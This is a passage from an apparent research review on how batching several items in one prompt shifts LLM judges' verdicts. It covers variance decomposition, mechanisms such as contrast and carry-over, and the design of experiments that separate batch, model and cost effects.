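In this formula, D is the share of the variance within a category that comes from the context. The next table compares the two effects for a judge whose AUROC would be 0.800 if the context had no influence.

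| D | Flip rate with the threshold at the median | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.800 |
| 1% | 4.5% | 0.799 |
| 4% | 9.0% | 0.795 |
| 10% | 14.4% | 0.788 |
| 25% | 23.0% | 0.767 |

At D = 10%, about one verdict in seven flips between two batches, but AUROC is only 0.012 lower, a difference that could easily go undetected in a small validation sample. Accuracy at a fixed threshold also changes little, because random shifts move almost as many items across the threshold in one direction as in the other.

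The formula covers only the random part of the context's effect. Going from single-item grading to batches can also move all the scores in the same direction, which AUROC does not measure. *Non-differential measurement error does not always bias diagnostic likelihood ratios* found that in simulated medical tests, random error lowered the AUROC but an equal shift in every sample had little or no effect. This is how Gemma-4-E4B could flag more than a third fewer comments in batches while its AUROC rose slightly. Comparing two batched partitions can't reveal such a shift either, because it affects both. Frohmann and colleagues therefore treat the difference between an item's average score in a batch and its score when graded alone separately from the variation between orders.

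### Separating order, position and membership

To separate the effects of membership, the neighbours' order and the item's own position, Xie and Alanwar redraw some of these while keeping the others fixed, then compare the verdicts before and after.

Let G be half the average squared difference between the two results. For yes-or-no decisions coded as 1 and 0, the squared difference is 1 for a flip and 0 otherwise, so G is half the flip rate. Half the squared difference between two independent draws is, on average, their variance, so G measures the variance that comes from whatever was redrawn. With O for order, P for position, M for membership and I for the interaction of position and membership, the four conditions give

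$$
\begin{aligned}
G_{\text{order}} &= O\\
G_{\text{order, position}} &= O + P + I\\
G_{\text{order, membership}} &= O + M + I\\
G_{\text{all three}} &= O + P + M + I.
\end{aligned}
$$

The interaction would be positive if, for example, a set of harsh comments affected the last item in the batch more than the first. Every condition redraws the order, because new neighbours cannot stand in the old neighbours' order. Subtraction then gives each component:

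$$
\begin{aligned}
M &= G_{\text{all three}} - G_{\text{order, position}}\\
P &= G_{\text{all three}} - G_{\text{order, membership}}\\
I &= G_{\text{order, position}} + G_{\text{order, membership}} - G_{\text{all three}} - G_{\text{order}}.
\end{aligned}
$$

For Qwen3-4B on the grading task, the flip rates were as follows. (The first is a weighted estimate, for a reason that comes up below.)

| Redrawn for each item | Decisions that changed |
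|---|---|
| Order of the neighbours | 9.3% |
| Order and position | 12.0% |
| Order and membership | 12.2% |
| All three | 13.5% |

Order therefore accounts for 9.3 of the 13.5 percentage points of flips (69%), membership for 13.5 − 12.0 = 1.5 (11%), position for 1.3 and the interaction for the remaining 1.4.

These shares make order look more dominant than it is, because the flip rate grows roughly with the square root of the variance. A factor that supplies half of the variance would by itself produce about 71% of the flips, while a factor that adds the last fifth of the variance raises the flip rate by only about 12%. Xie and Alanwar therefore also do the subtraction with D, which is 1 minus the correlation between the hidden scores behind the two decisions. They estimate that correlation for each condition from how often the two decisions were yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes and no-no. By this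 measure, order supplies 51% of the context's variance for Qwen3-4B on grading, membership 20%, position 18% and the interaction 10%.

The next table gives the range over the five smaller models on harm and grading.

| Component | Share of the context's variance | Share of the flips |
|---|---|---|
| Order | 0.42 to 0.69 | 0.62 to 0.80 |
| Position | 0.09 to 0.32 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Membership | 0.01 to 0.25 | 0.00 to 0.14 |
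| Interaction of position and membership | −0.07 to 0.18 | −0.02 to 0.16 |

A variance can't be negative, so the negative values for the interaction must be estimation error, and their intervals include zero. The membership estimates are also imprecise, and their intervals exclude zero in only six of the ten combinations of model and task. The later experiment with more orderings, in which the models graded every batch from two partitions in nine orders, gave more precise estimates of membership's share, 0.11–0.22.

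The content of the neighbours can matter a lot even when order has a large share. The order component includes any effect that depends on which neighbour is in which position, such as a weak answer receiving a lower grade when it directly follows an excellent one. If all 24 neighbours had the same text, changing their order would have no effect. Membership covers only the effect that remains after averaging over every arrangement of the same batch, so reshuffling the batch cannot remove it.

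Order and position also accounted for most of the variance in three of the four larger models. For Gemma-4-31B, the fourth, the estimated share of the interaction on grading was −0.37, with an interval entirely below zero. Under the theory, this share cannot be negative, so Xie and Alanwar do not break down the results for this model. They do not break down the star ratings either, because there was too little variance to divide.

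### The first position and the noise

To measure the effect of order alone, the researchers kept the items in positions 1, 7, 13, 19 and 25 fixed and shuffled the rest of the batch. Shuffling changed 4.0% of decisions in the first position, compared with 9.9–11.8% in the other four fixed positions. This fits the fact that no earlier verdicts can affect the first one.

The formula that Xie and Alanwar chose before the experiment counts the five fixed positions equally. This gives the first position too much weight, because it is one of the five but only one of the 25 positions in a batch. As a result, order looks less important than it is, and membership at a fixed position looks more important. With correct weights, the combined share of membership and its interaction with position falls from 0.22–0.44 to 0.10–0.30. The main effect of membership does not change, because its formula does not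 use the fixed positions.

When the researchers shuffled a whole batch, about one item in 25 ended up in its old position by chance, and these items can be used to check the weights. Decisions changed for 11.0% of them, which is closer to the weighted estimate of 10.8% than to the unweighted 9.6%.

The numerical noise also varies from one condition to the next, so its effect is counted as part of the effect of order. But the noise changed at most 2.1% of decisions. By the square-root law, that corresponds to less than 2% of the variance due to context, which is too little to explain the large share attributed to order.

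The subtraction also works on data with a known answer. Xie and Alanwar simulated verdicts in which order, position, membership and the interaction had shares of 0.11, 0.43, 0.24 and 0.22. Over twelve simulations, the average estimates were 0.13, 0.41, 0.24 and 0.22.

### Does the threshold model fit real verdicts?

Real judges need not have normally distributed scores. Moss and Grønneberg (2023), in *Partial Identification of Latent Correlations with Ordinal Data*, point out that a correlation estimated from scores cut into categories is guaranteed to be right only if the hidden scores are jointly normal. With no assumption about how each score is distributed, the same table of verdicts is compatible with any correlation between −1 and 1. The shares of variance therefore depend on the assumption of normality. The share of flips due to membership can be calculated without that assumption,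 by subtracting one flip rate from another.

A second check compares different thresholds. If all five levels of harm came from a single hidden score, D would be the same at every threshold. For Qwen3-4B, D was 0.058 when a rating of 1 or more counted as harmful, 0.089 at 2 or more, and 0.145 at 3 or more. Depending on the judge, the largest value was 1.4–2.8 times the smallest on harm and 3.2–5.2 times on stars. An estimate of D therefore applies only to one decision at one threshold. The experiment used a threshold of four stars, which gave the lowest D on the star scale for all five judges, so the choice of threshold partly explains why those decisions were so stable. Even so, D was at most 0.043 at any threshold on stars and at least 0.057 at any threshold on the other two tasks, excluding thresholds with fewer than 5% of decisions on one side.

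The most demanding check is whether the model, fitted only to pairs of conditions, predicts patterns in larger sets of verdicts:

| Pattern, on harm and grading | Average error of the prediction, in points |
|---|---|
| An item's decisions in six batches are not all the same | 0.4 |
| The majority over three batches differs from the majority over three others | 0.7 |
| An item gets one decision in both of two orders of a batch, and the opposite decision in both of two orders of another batch | 0.3 |

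These errors are small given that the first pattern occurred for 24.5–49.9% of items. The third pattern, which a membership effect would produce, occurred for 2.5–5.2% of items. When Xie and Alanwar set the membership effect to zero in the model, the predicted share was too low in all ten combinations of model and task.

Another assumption of the model is that the context shifts every item's score by the same typical amount. The fit gets worse as the number of batches grows. With fifteen batches per item, the share of items that received differing decisions was 1.8 points higher than predicted (95% interval 1.4 to 2.2). Majority votes over three batches, however, differed slightly less often than predicted. Xie and Alanwar take this to suggest that the context matters more for some items than for others. If so, the square-root law describes the average over a collection of items and may be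 far off for any particular answer or comment.

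## How neighbouring items alter a verdict

Flip rates tell us that a verdict depends on the batch, but not what the judge does with the other items. When Qwen3-4B marked down the answer about the range of tolerance in batch A, it may have compared the answer with better ones, continued a run of low grades, or given it a grade meant for another student. At least five mechanisms are possible, and each predicts a different pattern:

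- Contrast: the judge compares an item with its neighbours, so the item scores lower among strong neighbours and higher among weak ones.
- Carry-over: the judge tends to repeat the verdicts it has already written, so an item scores lower after a run of low scores. The first verdict in a reply is immune.
- Uneven attention: the judge takes more notice of some positions than others, so a verdict changes when the item or an influential neighbour moves.
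- A typical share: the judge drifts towards a usual proportion of positive verdicts, so it gives too many when few items deserve one and too few when most do.
- Misplaced verdicts: the judge skips an item or writes its verdict under another item's label. Some verdicts then fit a neighbour better than the item itself, and this happens more often in long batches.

Several of these effects can operate at once. Contrast and carry-over push verdicts in opposite directions, so good neighbouring items could have no average effect on a judge that is subject to both.

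### Relevant or irrelevant passages before the same targets

In *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) chose the neighbouring passages deliberately. They used ten search queries, such as how long the life cycle of a flea is, with passages that people had graded from 0 to 3. Each batch ended with four or eight target passages with a human grade of 2, preceded by four or eight passages whose human grades were either all 3 or all 0. They ran 20 trials per query. The targets and the batch size were the same in both versions, so any systematic difference in the targets' scores must come from the leading passages or the verdicts on them.

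The table shows how each judge scored the targets after relevant passages, compared with the same targets after irrelevant ones.

| Judge | 4 leading, 4 targets | 4 leading, 8 targets | 8 leading, 8 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| GPT-4 | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Llama 2 13B | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Llama 2 70B | Lower | No clear difference (p = 0.434) | Higher (p = 0.049) |

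The usual effect is contrast, which researchers had already found in people who judge documents one after another. Carry-over would have the opposite effect, as would misplaced verdicts, because a 3 meant for a leading passage would raise a target's score. Either may still have occurred, but contrast had the larger effect. Keeping to a typical share of high scores would produce the same result as contrast, since a judge that has just given four high scores might give lower scores to the next passages. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the leading passages' texts from that of their scores, because the judge had written those scores before it reached the targets.

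The reversal for Llama 2 70B is weak evidence, because one p-value of 0.049 is unsurprising among twelve comparisons. The effect also varied by query. In the shortest batches, GPT-4 showed contrast on nine of the ten queries and the other three judges on eight. On a query about Medicare's definition of mechanical ventilation, none of the four judges showed contrast, and GPT-4 showed the opposite effect. Real batches rarely open with a run of perfect or useless passages, so contrast should usually be weaker than here.

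Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) repeated the design with GPT-3.5 and two Llama 3 models on 49 queries, using targets with a human grade of 1 as well as 2. They tested whether telling the judge to adopt a personality, such as "high openness" or "low neuroticism", made it less susceptible. They tried ten personalities in eight settings per model and counted how often the gap between the two versions was smaller than without a personality.

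No personality reduced the gap in every setting for every model. High agreeableness reduced it in all eight settings for both Llama models but in none for GPT-3.5. Low neuroticism was the most consistent across models, reducing the gap in six of eight settings for each. Overall, the gap was smaller in 136 of 240 comparisons (57%), compared with the roughly 50% expected if the instructions had no effect.

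The follow-up provides little evidence about mechanisms because it reports neither the direction nor the size of the gap. We can't tell whether the Llama 3 models show contrast at all. The study also did not measure accuracy, so a smaller gap is not necessarily an improvement. For example, a judge that gave every passage the same score would have no gap.

### Ordinary neighbours

In *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking*, Huang, Madala and colleagues (2025) also tested actual batches, but with neighbours from ordinary search results. They trained a Qwen2.5-7B model to pick out the relevant passages in a batch. For each query, the model judged one relevant passage 30 times in each of three conditions. The table shows how much its yes-or-no verdict on that passage varied.

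| Batch size | Same batch every time | Same passages, new order | New neighbours and order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.063 | 0.076 | 0.083 |
| 10 | 0.062 | 0.103 | 0.113 |

The variance in the first column comes from randomness in the model's word choice. In batches of ten, shuffling added 0.041, or 36% of the final total, and new neighbours added another 0.010, or 9%. The choice of neighbours therefore accounts for about a fifth of the variance due to context, which excludes random word choice. That is close to the 11–22% that Xie and Alanwar estimated for membership, although the two studies measure variance on different scales. The judge recognised the relevant passage in only 26–28% of cases in every condition, so the effect again did not show up in its accuracy.

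Huang and colleagues suggest that a neighbouring item could also alter a verdict by supplying a missing fact. Suppose the query asks about the ecological role of sea otters in kelp forests. A passage about sea urchins destroying kelp looks irrelevant by itself, but relevant next to a passage explaining that otters eat urchins. This example illustrates the possibility but does not test it. The effect should matter less for student answers that each come with their own reference answer.

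### Earlier verdicts in conversations and notes

Two studies of how earlier verdicts affect later ones are relevant to batching, but neither puts several items in one prompt for separate verdicts. In *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026), twelve models answered yes-or-no questions about code, forum comments and meals, either at the start of a conversation or after 5 to 50 scripted turns about other items. The scripted answers were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. In 15.3% of the combinations of model, item and history, the model's most common answer differed from the one it gave without a history.

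Five turns had about the same effect as 50. For two small models, it also made no difference whether five one-sided turns came at the start of a 50-turn conversation, at the end or spread throughout. Verdicts shifted about twice as much on items where a model was already unsure as on those where it always gave the same answer. When Temkit replaced 50 earlier code reviews with factual questions, such as the capital of France, the shift fell from 30 to 5 percentage points for GPT-4.1 Nano and from 45 to 18 for Llama 3.2 3B. Earlier judgements therefore affect verdicts more than other earlier text does, which is consistent with the finding that padding a prompt with background text did not lower accuracy.

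The direction of the effect is less certain. Temkit concludes that models drift towards the prevailing answer, and most strongly towards "no". But the study's score measures the change in how often a model gives the prevailing answer, and it averages −0.113 after mostly-"no" histories. By that definition, the models said "no" less often. On the code reviews, Llama 3.2 3B gave "yes" a probability of only 0.14 without a history, so its share of "no" answers could not have risen by 45 points. In a direct check of both small models' probabilities, one-sided histories of either kind made "yes" more likely. The study is good evidence that earlier judgements can change later ones, but not that they make the same answer more likely.

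Temkit also had three models each judge 21 items in one conversation, with the model's own earlier answers as the history. When the items were sorted from acceptable to unacceptable, the share of "no" answers rose from 7% to 100%. A perfect judge would show much the same rise, and the overall difference between judging the items this way and judging them separately was not distinguishable from zero.

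*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany et al., 2026) tested anchoring, a pull towards a value the judge has already seen. Each prompt contained one answer. Some also included a note that the answer was a revision and that an earlier attempt had received a certain score, drawn at random from below 4 on a scale from 0 to 5. Seven of eight judges scored the same answers lower when the note was present, by up to 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. In a separate test with human labels, GPT-4.1 classified 167 messages correctly without a note. When a note gave a wrong label, it switched to that label for 17 of them (10%).

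These results apply only loosely to batches, because an earlier score for the same piece of work is reasonable evidence about its quality, while a score for another student's answer is not. The note also included the news that an earlier attempt had fallen short, which may have mattered more than the number. In a closer look at one creative text, GPT-4.1's average score fell from 5.00 to 4.36 with the note, but the probabilities it assigned to each score were almost the same whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9.

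### Position, typical shares and lost verdicts

In *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) studied how attention varies with an item's position, using prompts that contained many items but asked for only one answer. Fifteen models had to say which of two labels applied to most of 2,000 simple items. One label applied to 1,100 items and the other to 900. Each model's accuracy differed by at least 40 points between the best and worst of seven item orders. Models generally did best when the majority items came first, and more than half did worst when those items were in the middle.

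Each order had only about 30 runs per model, so picking the best and worst orders after the fact exaggerates the gap between them. Still, the advantage of early items was widespread. The researchers also read 222 reasoning records that led to wrong answers. In 72% of them, the model mainly went through items from the beginning, typically stopping within the first 200. A judge that has to write a verdict for every item can't stop early, so attention may be more even in batched judging. The best evidence from actual batches is still Frohmann and colleagues' finding that reordering changed which passages a filter kept.

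An earlier paper, *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026), found that shuffling the items had little effect on how often models counted labels correctly. The results are compatible because a random shuffle leaves both labels spread throughout the prompt.

In one version of that experiment, the models first had to label every numbered item. Replies that the program couldn't read became much more common above 200 items and made up nearly 30% of replies at 2,000. The researchers also checked for "key mistakes", in which the numbers in the reply don't run from 1 to the number of items. This check catches a missing label but not two swapped labels, which may have occurred in GPT-4o's batches of 16 translations.

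Misplaced verdicts can't explain everything. In their earlier work on Chinese comments, Xie and Alanwar put borderline target comments among harmless or harmful neighbours. The neighbours still affected the verdict when the question quoted the target comment, and when the model could copy the target word for word. This happened in the closed model and in four of five open models.

The main evidence that batching moves judges towards a typical share of positive verdicts comes from literature screening, where it made a model include more papers when few were relevant and fewer when about half were. But judges do not all move towards one half. In batches, Gemma-4-E4B went from flagging 49% of comments to 31%, and Qwen3-4B went from marking 43% of student answers correct to 34%. Gemma-4-E4B marked 48% of student answers correct in batches, so if judges do have a typical share, it depends on the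 task.

### Editing a reply before the target's verdict

In an ordinary batch, different neighbours bring both different texts and different verdicts. Xie and Alanwar separated the two by editing the judge's reply partway through:

1. The judge grades batch A, which contains a target item in the 13th or last position and 24 random neighbours.
2. The judge grades batch B, which has the same target but other neighbours.
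3. The researchers cut off the reply to batch A just before the target's grade. They then replace the earlier verdicts with those from batch B, the neighbours' texts with those from batch B, or both.
4. They read the model's probabilities for the next digit and add up those that count as a yes. If the sum is at least 0.5, the decision is yes.

They did this with 200 targets each for harm and grading. Depending on the model and task, replacing only the verdicts changed 7–23% of decisions, replacing only the texts changed 9–26%, and replacing both changed 9–22%. Without any edits, the procedure reproduced 97.8–99.5% of the original verdicts. Both the verdicts and the texts of neighbouring items can therefore change a decision, and neither has a clearly stronger effect.

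In all ten combinations of model and task, replacing both the verdicts and the texts of neighbouring items changed fewer decisions than the two separate replacements added together. In seven combinations, it changed fewer than either replacement did alone. For Qwen3-4B on grading, replacing the verdicts changed 11% of decisions, replacing the texts changed 15%, and replacing both changed 12%.

To see why, let ζ be the probability of a yes, with one letter for the source of the texts and another for the source of the verdicts. ζ_BA, for example, has texts from B and verdicts from A. If texts and verdicts each contributed a separate amount, the effect of replacing both would equal the sum of the separate effects, and the following difference would be zero:

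$$J = (\zeta_{BB}-\zeta_{AA}) - (\zeta_{BA}-\zeta_{AA}) - (\zeta_{AB}-\zeta_{AA}) = \zeta_{AA}+\zeta_{BB}-\zeta_{AB}-\zeta_{BA}.$$

At the other extreme, the four probabilities could be as unrelated as those from four random batches. If each had variance σ² around the target's average, a single replacement would have a mean squared effect of 2σ², and J would have a mean square of 4σ², twice as large. The measured ratio was close to 2 in nine of the ten combinations, so replacing either the texts or the verdicts changes the target's probability almost as much as drawing a new batch.

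A simpler explanation might be that texts and verdicts push in opposite directions and partly cancel. Strong neighbours could lower the target's grade by comparison while their high grades raise it. Probabilities also can't go beyond 0 or 1, which could hide an effect that adds up on some other scale. Xie and Alanwar ruled out both as complete explanations by looking for a pattern like this one, with invented numbers:

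| | Verdicts from A | Verdicts from B |
|---|---|---|
| Texts from A | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Texts from B | 0.60 | 0.90 |

Changing from A's texts to B's lowers the probability when the verdicts are A's but raises it when they are B's. If the effects of texts and verdicts were additive on some scale, changing the texts would move the probability in the same direction both times. But in 349 of 3,991 cases (8.7%), the two matched combinations (A's texts with A's verdicts, and B's with B's) were both more than 0.2 above the two mismatched ones, or both more than 0.2 below them. Numerical noise could account for about 60 of these cases, or 115 on a pessimistic estimate.

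In 95% of the 349 cases, the mismatched combinations had probabilities closer to 0.5 than the matched ones did, as in the table. Verdicts that don't fit the texts therefore tend to make the judge less certain, but they seldom reverse its decision. Both matched combinations gave one decision and both mismatched ones the other in only 1.8% of all cases. Some of the changes from replacing only texts or only verdicts must come from the mismatch itself, so the percentages don't show how much texts and verdicts each contribute in an ordinary batch.

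### Do later verdicts follow earlier ones?

Other edits show that the content of the earlier verdicts matters. Shuffling the judge's verdicts among the neighbours changed 5–19% of decisions. A tendency to give each grade its typical share can't explain this, because shuffling leaves the number of each grade the same. Replacing the verdicts with those the judge gave when it graded each neighbour alone changed only 2–12% of decisions, perhaps because these verdicts still fit the texts.

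Xie and Alanwar report how many decisions changed but not in which direction. Even so, some of their numbers are too large for contrast alone to explain. Gemma-4-E4B flagged about 31% of comments in batches, and 54% of its decisions changed when every earlier verdict was set to the highest level of harm. If it normally flagged the targets at about the same rate, at most 31% could have changed from yes to no, so at least 23% must have changed from no to yes, following the earlier verdicts. Qwen3-4B flagged about 60% of comments, and setting every earlier verdict to the lowest level changed 62% of its decisions. On the same assumption, at most 40% could have changed from no to yes, so at least 22% must have changed from yes to no.

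A judge is unlikely to write such uniform verdicts, and Xie and Alanwar don't base their conclusions on these edits. But a milder edit gave similar evidence. Lowering each earlier grade by one level, where possible, changed 54% of Granite-3.3-8B's decisions on student answers. It normally marked about 59% of answers correct, so even if its decisions on all the others changed, at least 13% of all decisions must have dropped from correct to a lower grade.

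This effect is carry-over, whereas the passages in Chen and colleagues (2024) produced contrast. The models and tasks differ, but both effects could occur in the same batch. A good neighbour's text could lower the verdict on another item, while the neighbour's score could raise it. The following table gives the best evidence for each mechanism and a result that would count against it.

| Mechanism | Best evidence | What would count against it |
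|---|---|---|
| Contrast | Chen and colleagues (2024): three of four judges scored targets lower after relevant passages at every batch length | With earlier verdicts held fixed, stronger neighbours leave the target's score unchanged or raise it |
| Carry-over | Xie and Alanwar: extreme earlier verdicts pulled many targets in the same direction | With texts held fixed, higher earlier verdicts leave the target's score unchanged or lower it |
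| Uneven attention | Frohmann and colleagues: a new order changed which passages a filter kept, even for scorers with nearly equal ranking quality | Moving an item or a chosen neighbour, with the rest of the batch in the same order, makes no difference |
| Typical share | Screening of literature reviews: the shift reversed in the one review where about half the papers were relevant | The share of positive verdicts follows the share of deserving items as closely in batches as in single-item grading |
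| Misplaced or missing verdicts | Chen and colleagues (2026): unreadable replies approached 30% at 2,000 items | Every label is present, and changed verdicts match the neighbours' single-item verdicts no more often than chance predicts |

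## Designing a test that separates batch, model and cost effects

A tester needs separate comparisons to find out whether batching lowers a judge's agreement with people, whether the other items in a batch change its verdicts, and which setup agrees best with people for a given budget.

You can test agreement with people by having the same model judge the same items alone and in batches, then comparing both sets of verdicts with human labels. Testing how the other items in a batch affect a verdict requires no labels, because you can keep the batch size fixed, put the same items in different batches and count the verdicts that change. To find the best setup for a budget, you can compare combinations of model, batch size and number of votes that cost the same. A small model that judges one item at a time belongs only in the budget comparison, because changing the model would confound the other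 two tests.

Each question has to be answered separately. The judges that Xie and Alanwar tested had nearly the same AUROC when they judged items in batches as when they judged them one at a time, even though many of their decisions depended on the batch. A batched judge can also be the best one a school can afford even if batching lowers its accuracy by 2 points.

### What else changes with the batch size

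A team that starts batching to save money may at the same time switch to a cheaper model and rewrite the prompt to ask for a list of verdicts. If agreement then falls, batching is only one of several possible causes.

| What often changes along with batch size | Control |
|---|---|
| The model | Run every model at every batch size |
| Wording and output format | Use the batch template for single items too, with one entry in the list |
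| Worked examples | Put the same examples in every prompt, in the same order |
| Reasoning tokens per item | Turn reasoning off in every run, or record the tokens and repeat the test at several reasoning settings |
| Truncated or unreadable replies | Raise the output limit with the batch size, enforce one format, and count missing verdicts both as errors and separately |
| Prompt length | Add runs with neutral text in place of the neighbours |
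| Grouping by source, such as one class or one comment thread | Assign items to batches at random, and test the natural grouping as a separate condition |

Output limits alone can produce larger differences than batching does. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) gave Qwen3-8B 1,319 school mathematics problems and varied only the maximum length of its replies. Accuracy was 0.08% with a limit of 8 tokens, 51.6% with 256, where 59% of replies were cut off, and 93.2% with 1,024. A limit that is long enough for one verdict can cut off a reply with 25, so the limit has to increase with batch size and be high enough that almost no reply reaches it. A high limit adds few tokens, because models usually stop when they have finished. In Verma's test, raising the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens increased the average reply from 290 tokens to 293.

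The program that extracts answers from the replies can also change the measured accuracy. When Verma scored one saved set of replies with three rules for finding the answer, accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 90.4%. In a pilot study for *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) could not extract a verdict from about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies because they reached the output limit first. Forcing the judge to fill in fixed fields almost eliminated the problem. This constraint may affect verdicts, so if the batched runs use it, the single-item runs should too.

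The amount of reasoning is harder to hold constant. In *Reasoning Under Constraint*, Srivastava, Bidhan and colleagues (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 questions from 13 benchmarks. When the models answered questions in batches of 15 instead of one at a time, their average reasoning tokens per question fell from 2,950 to 710 and accuracy rose from 75.0% to 78.2%. Part of that rise may have occurred because some single-question replies used up their token allowance before giving an answer and were counted as wrong. When told to think in no more than 100 tokens, the models either ignored the instruction or became less accurate.

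Whether to control for reasoning depends on the question. A user who wants to know how well a batched judge will work in practice should not control for it, since using fewer tokens per item is one of batching's effects. Someone who wants to know whether items in a batch interfere with each other should turn reasoning off, or compare runs that used similar numbers of tokens per item.

Worked examples can change unintentionally between conditions. Pipal and colleagues used the same examples at every batch size, but not in their test of extra variables. Their single-variable prompts had 4 to 12 examples, while the prompts with 4, 10 or 25 variables all had 28. Comparing 1 variable with 25 therefore mixes the effects of more questions and more examples, while comparing 4 with 25 does not. GPT-5-nano also received an extra system prompt because it sometimes refused to label large batches in early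 runs. Comparisons between it and the other models therefore include a difference in wording.

The choice of items can also bias the result. In their study of counting labels across many items, Chen and colleagues kept only items that every model had classified correctly when given alone. This suited their aim of finding failures that appear only with many items. In a test of batching, the same filter would fix single-item accuracy at 100%, so batching could lower accuracy but never raise it. Items should therefore be chosen before anyone has seen a verdict on them.

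### Why model and batch size must be crossed

Suppose a strong judge agrees with human labels on 90% of items when it grades them one at a time and 88% when it grades them in batches, while a weak judge agrees on 84% and 78%. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is realistic.

| | Alone | Batched | Effect of batching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong judge | 90 | 88 | −2 |
| Weak judge | 84 | 78 | −6 |
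| Effect of the weaker judge | −6 | −10 | −4 (interaction) |

A team that goes from the strong judge alone to the weak judge in batches loses 12 points, and those two results can't tell it why. Batching costs 2 points or 6 points, depending on the judge, and the weaker judge costs 6 points or 10, depending on the batch size. The interaction is the difference between the two batch effects:

$$(78-84)-(88-90)=-4.$$

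The 12-point loss consists of 2 points from batching with the strong judge, 6 from using the weak judge on single items, and 4 that appear only when the team makes both changes. If the team blamed batching for the whole loss, it might keep the weak judge and go back to single items. That would give 84% agreement, compared with 88% for the strong judge with batches.

Differences between models can be much larger than the effect of batching. For the review of methods for detecting badly structured code, *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* reports an F2 of 0.705 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.409 for GPT-5-mini when each screened papers one at a time. That gap is almost nine times the 0.034 drop in Llama's F2 when it screened papers in batches. Anyone who compared Llama screening single papers with GPT-5-mini screening batches would therefore learn very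 little about batching.

Every model therefore has to run at every batch size, on the same items and in the same batches. This need not be expensive. Pipal and colleagues ran each of eight models at nine batch sizes, and their whole study, with 963,151 labels, cost about $152.

### The runs, in order

The plan below uses one model, 2,000 items and a main batch size of 25. The targets in the last two rows are 200 of these items, no two in the same prompt, each at a position chosen in advance.

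| Run | Calls | Compare with | What the difference shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch template with one item | 2,000 | The existing single-item prompt, if there is one | Effect of wording and format |
| Batches of 5, 25 and 100 | 500 | Batch template with one item | Total effect of batching at each size |
| Two more random partitions into batches of 25 | 160 | The first partition, and each other | Effect of neighbours, order and position together, plus noise |
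| First partition repeated unchanged, with renamed labels, and with a reworded instruction | 240 | The first partition | Baseline flip rate in batches |
| 500 single items repeated unchanged and with a reworded instruction | 1,000 | The same items in the first run | Baseline flip rate for single items |
| Targets among neutral filler, and among 24 random neighbours | 400 | The same targets alone, and each other | Effect of length, then of real neighbours |
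| Targets among two kinds of chosen neighbours | 400 | Each other | Which neighbours matter, and in which direction |

The total is 4,700 calls, of which single-item prompts make up 3,000. A second model doubles it.

The single-item template comes first because every later comparison depends on it. Its wording also affects the results. Xie and Alanwar compared the majority verdict from fifteen batches with the verdicts from two versions of the single-item prompt. Rewording the prompt changed the share of disagreements by −4.5 to +1.7 points, depending on the model and task.

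The test can compare batch sizes by shuffling the items once and cutting the same list into batches of 5, 25 and 100. Each batch of 5 then lies inside a batch of 25, so a larger batch size adds neighbours without removing any, although it can move an item to a later position. Differences between sizes combine the effects of a longer prompt, more decisions and more neighbours.

Testing three partitions at the same batch size helps distinguish random scatter from a consistent shift. If an item receives the same verdict in all three but a different one when judged alone, a shift is more likely. On harm and grading, Xie and Alanwar found that all three batched decisions differed from the single-item decision for 3.5–10.2% of items. To also separate the effect of batch membership from those of order and position, a user can add the partial redraws described earlier.

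The single-item and batched runs should alternate in time. If all the single-item calls run in one week and all the batched calls in the next, an unannounced model update will look like an effect of batching.

### Neutral filler and chosen neighbours

Replacing the neighbours with neutral text keeps the target's position and the prompt's length the same, but the judge gives only one verdict. If agreement is lower than with the one-item prompt, the extra length is the likely cause. If agreement is lower still with the real neighbours, the cause is either their content or the extra verdicts. An optional run can separate these two causes by including the neighbours but asking for a verdict only on the target, though this slightly changes the instruction.

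The filler should be ordinary, visible text unrelated to the task, because whitespace can lower accuracy much more than neutral text does. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on a multiple-choice test with and without 4,096 tokens of padding. Accuracy was 59.1% without padding, 57.5% with neutral text and 36.0% with whitespace. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) padded prompts with whitespace, so its conclusion that length by itself lowers accuracy may not hold for neutral text.

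Liu also had models find a code number in a long text. With 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, they were right 96–99% of the time. When a mask hid the same filler but left token positions unchanged, they were right only about half the time. When the filler was instead made of statements in the same form as the target, some giving a different number for the same code, accuracy fell to 11–21% in texts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. These were small models on an artificial task, but the results show why the filler must not resemble the items.

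Neutral filler should be tested at the length of the real batches, because even neutral text can reduce accuracy in long prompts. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), it made almost no difference at 8,000 tokens, but at 32,000 one Qwen model was 29 points less accurate when the question was in the middle than when it was at the end. To look for misplaced answers, a test can compare each wrong answer with the correct answers to the other questions in the prompt. In the same study, when the filler consisted of other questions, 76% of the wrong answers in the middle position matched one of those correct answers, compared with 22% at the end.

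Deleting the neighbours' texts while leaving their verdicts in the reply can also change the target's verdict, so it isn't a neutral control. When Xie and Alanwar replaced every neighbour's text with a dash, 12–41% of target decisions changed, perhaps because the earlier verdicts no longer matched any text. If adding neutral filler has no effect, batching could still have one, because Chen and colleagues found that the number of items had a stronger effect than the length of the prompt.

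The two versions of a batch should differ in only one property of the neighbouring answers. To test for contrast and carry-over, one version can surround a student's answer (the target) with strong answers and the other with weak ones. If the target's grade is lower among strong answers, contrast has the larger effect, and if it is higher, carry-over does. To test whether difficult items make the verdict on the target less accurate, one version can use easy neighbours and the other hard ones, with the same mix of human grades in both. Easy neighbours could be answers on which all human raters agreed, and hard ones those on which they disagreed.

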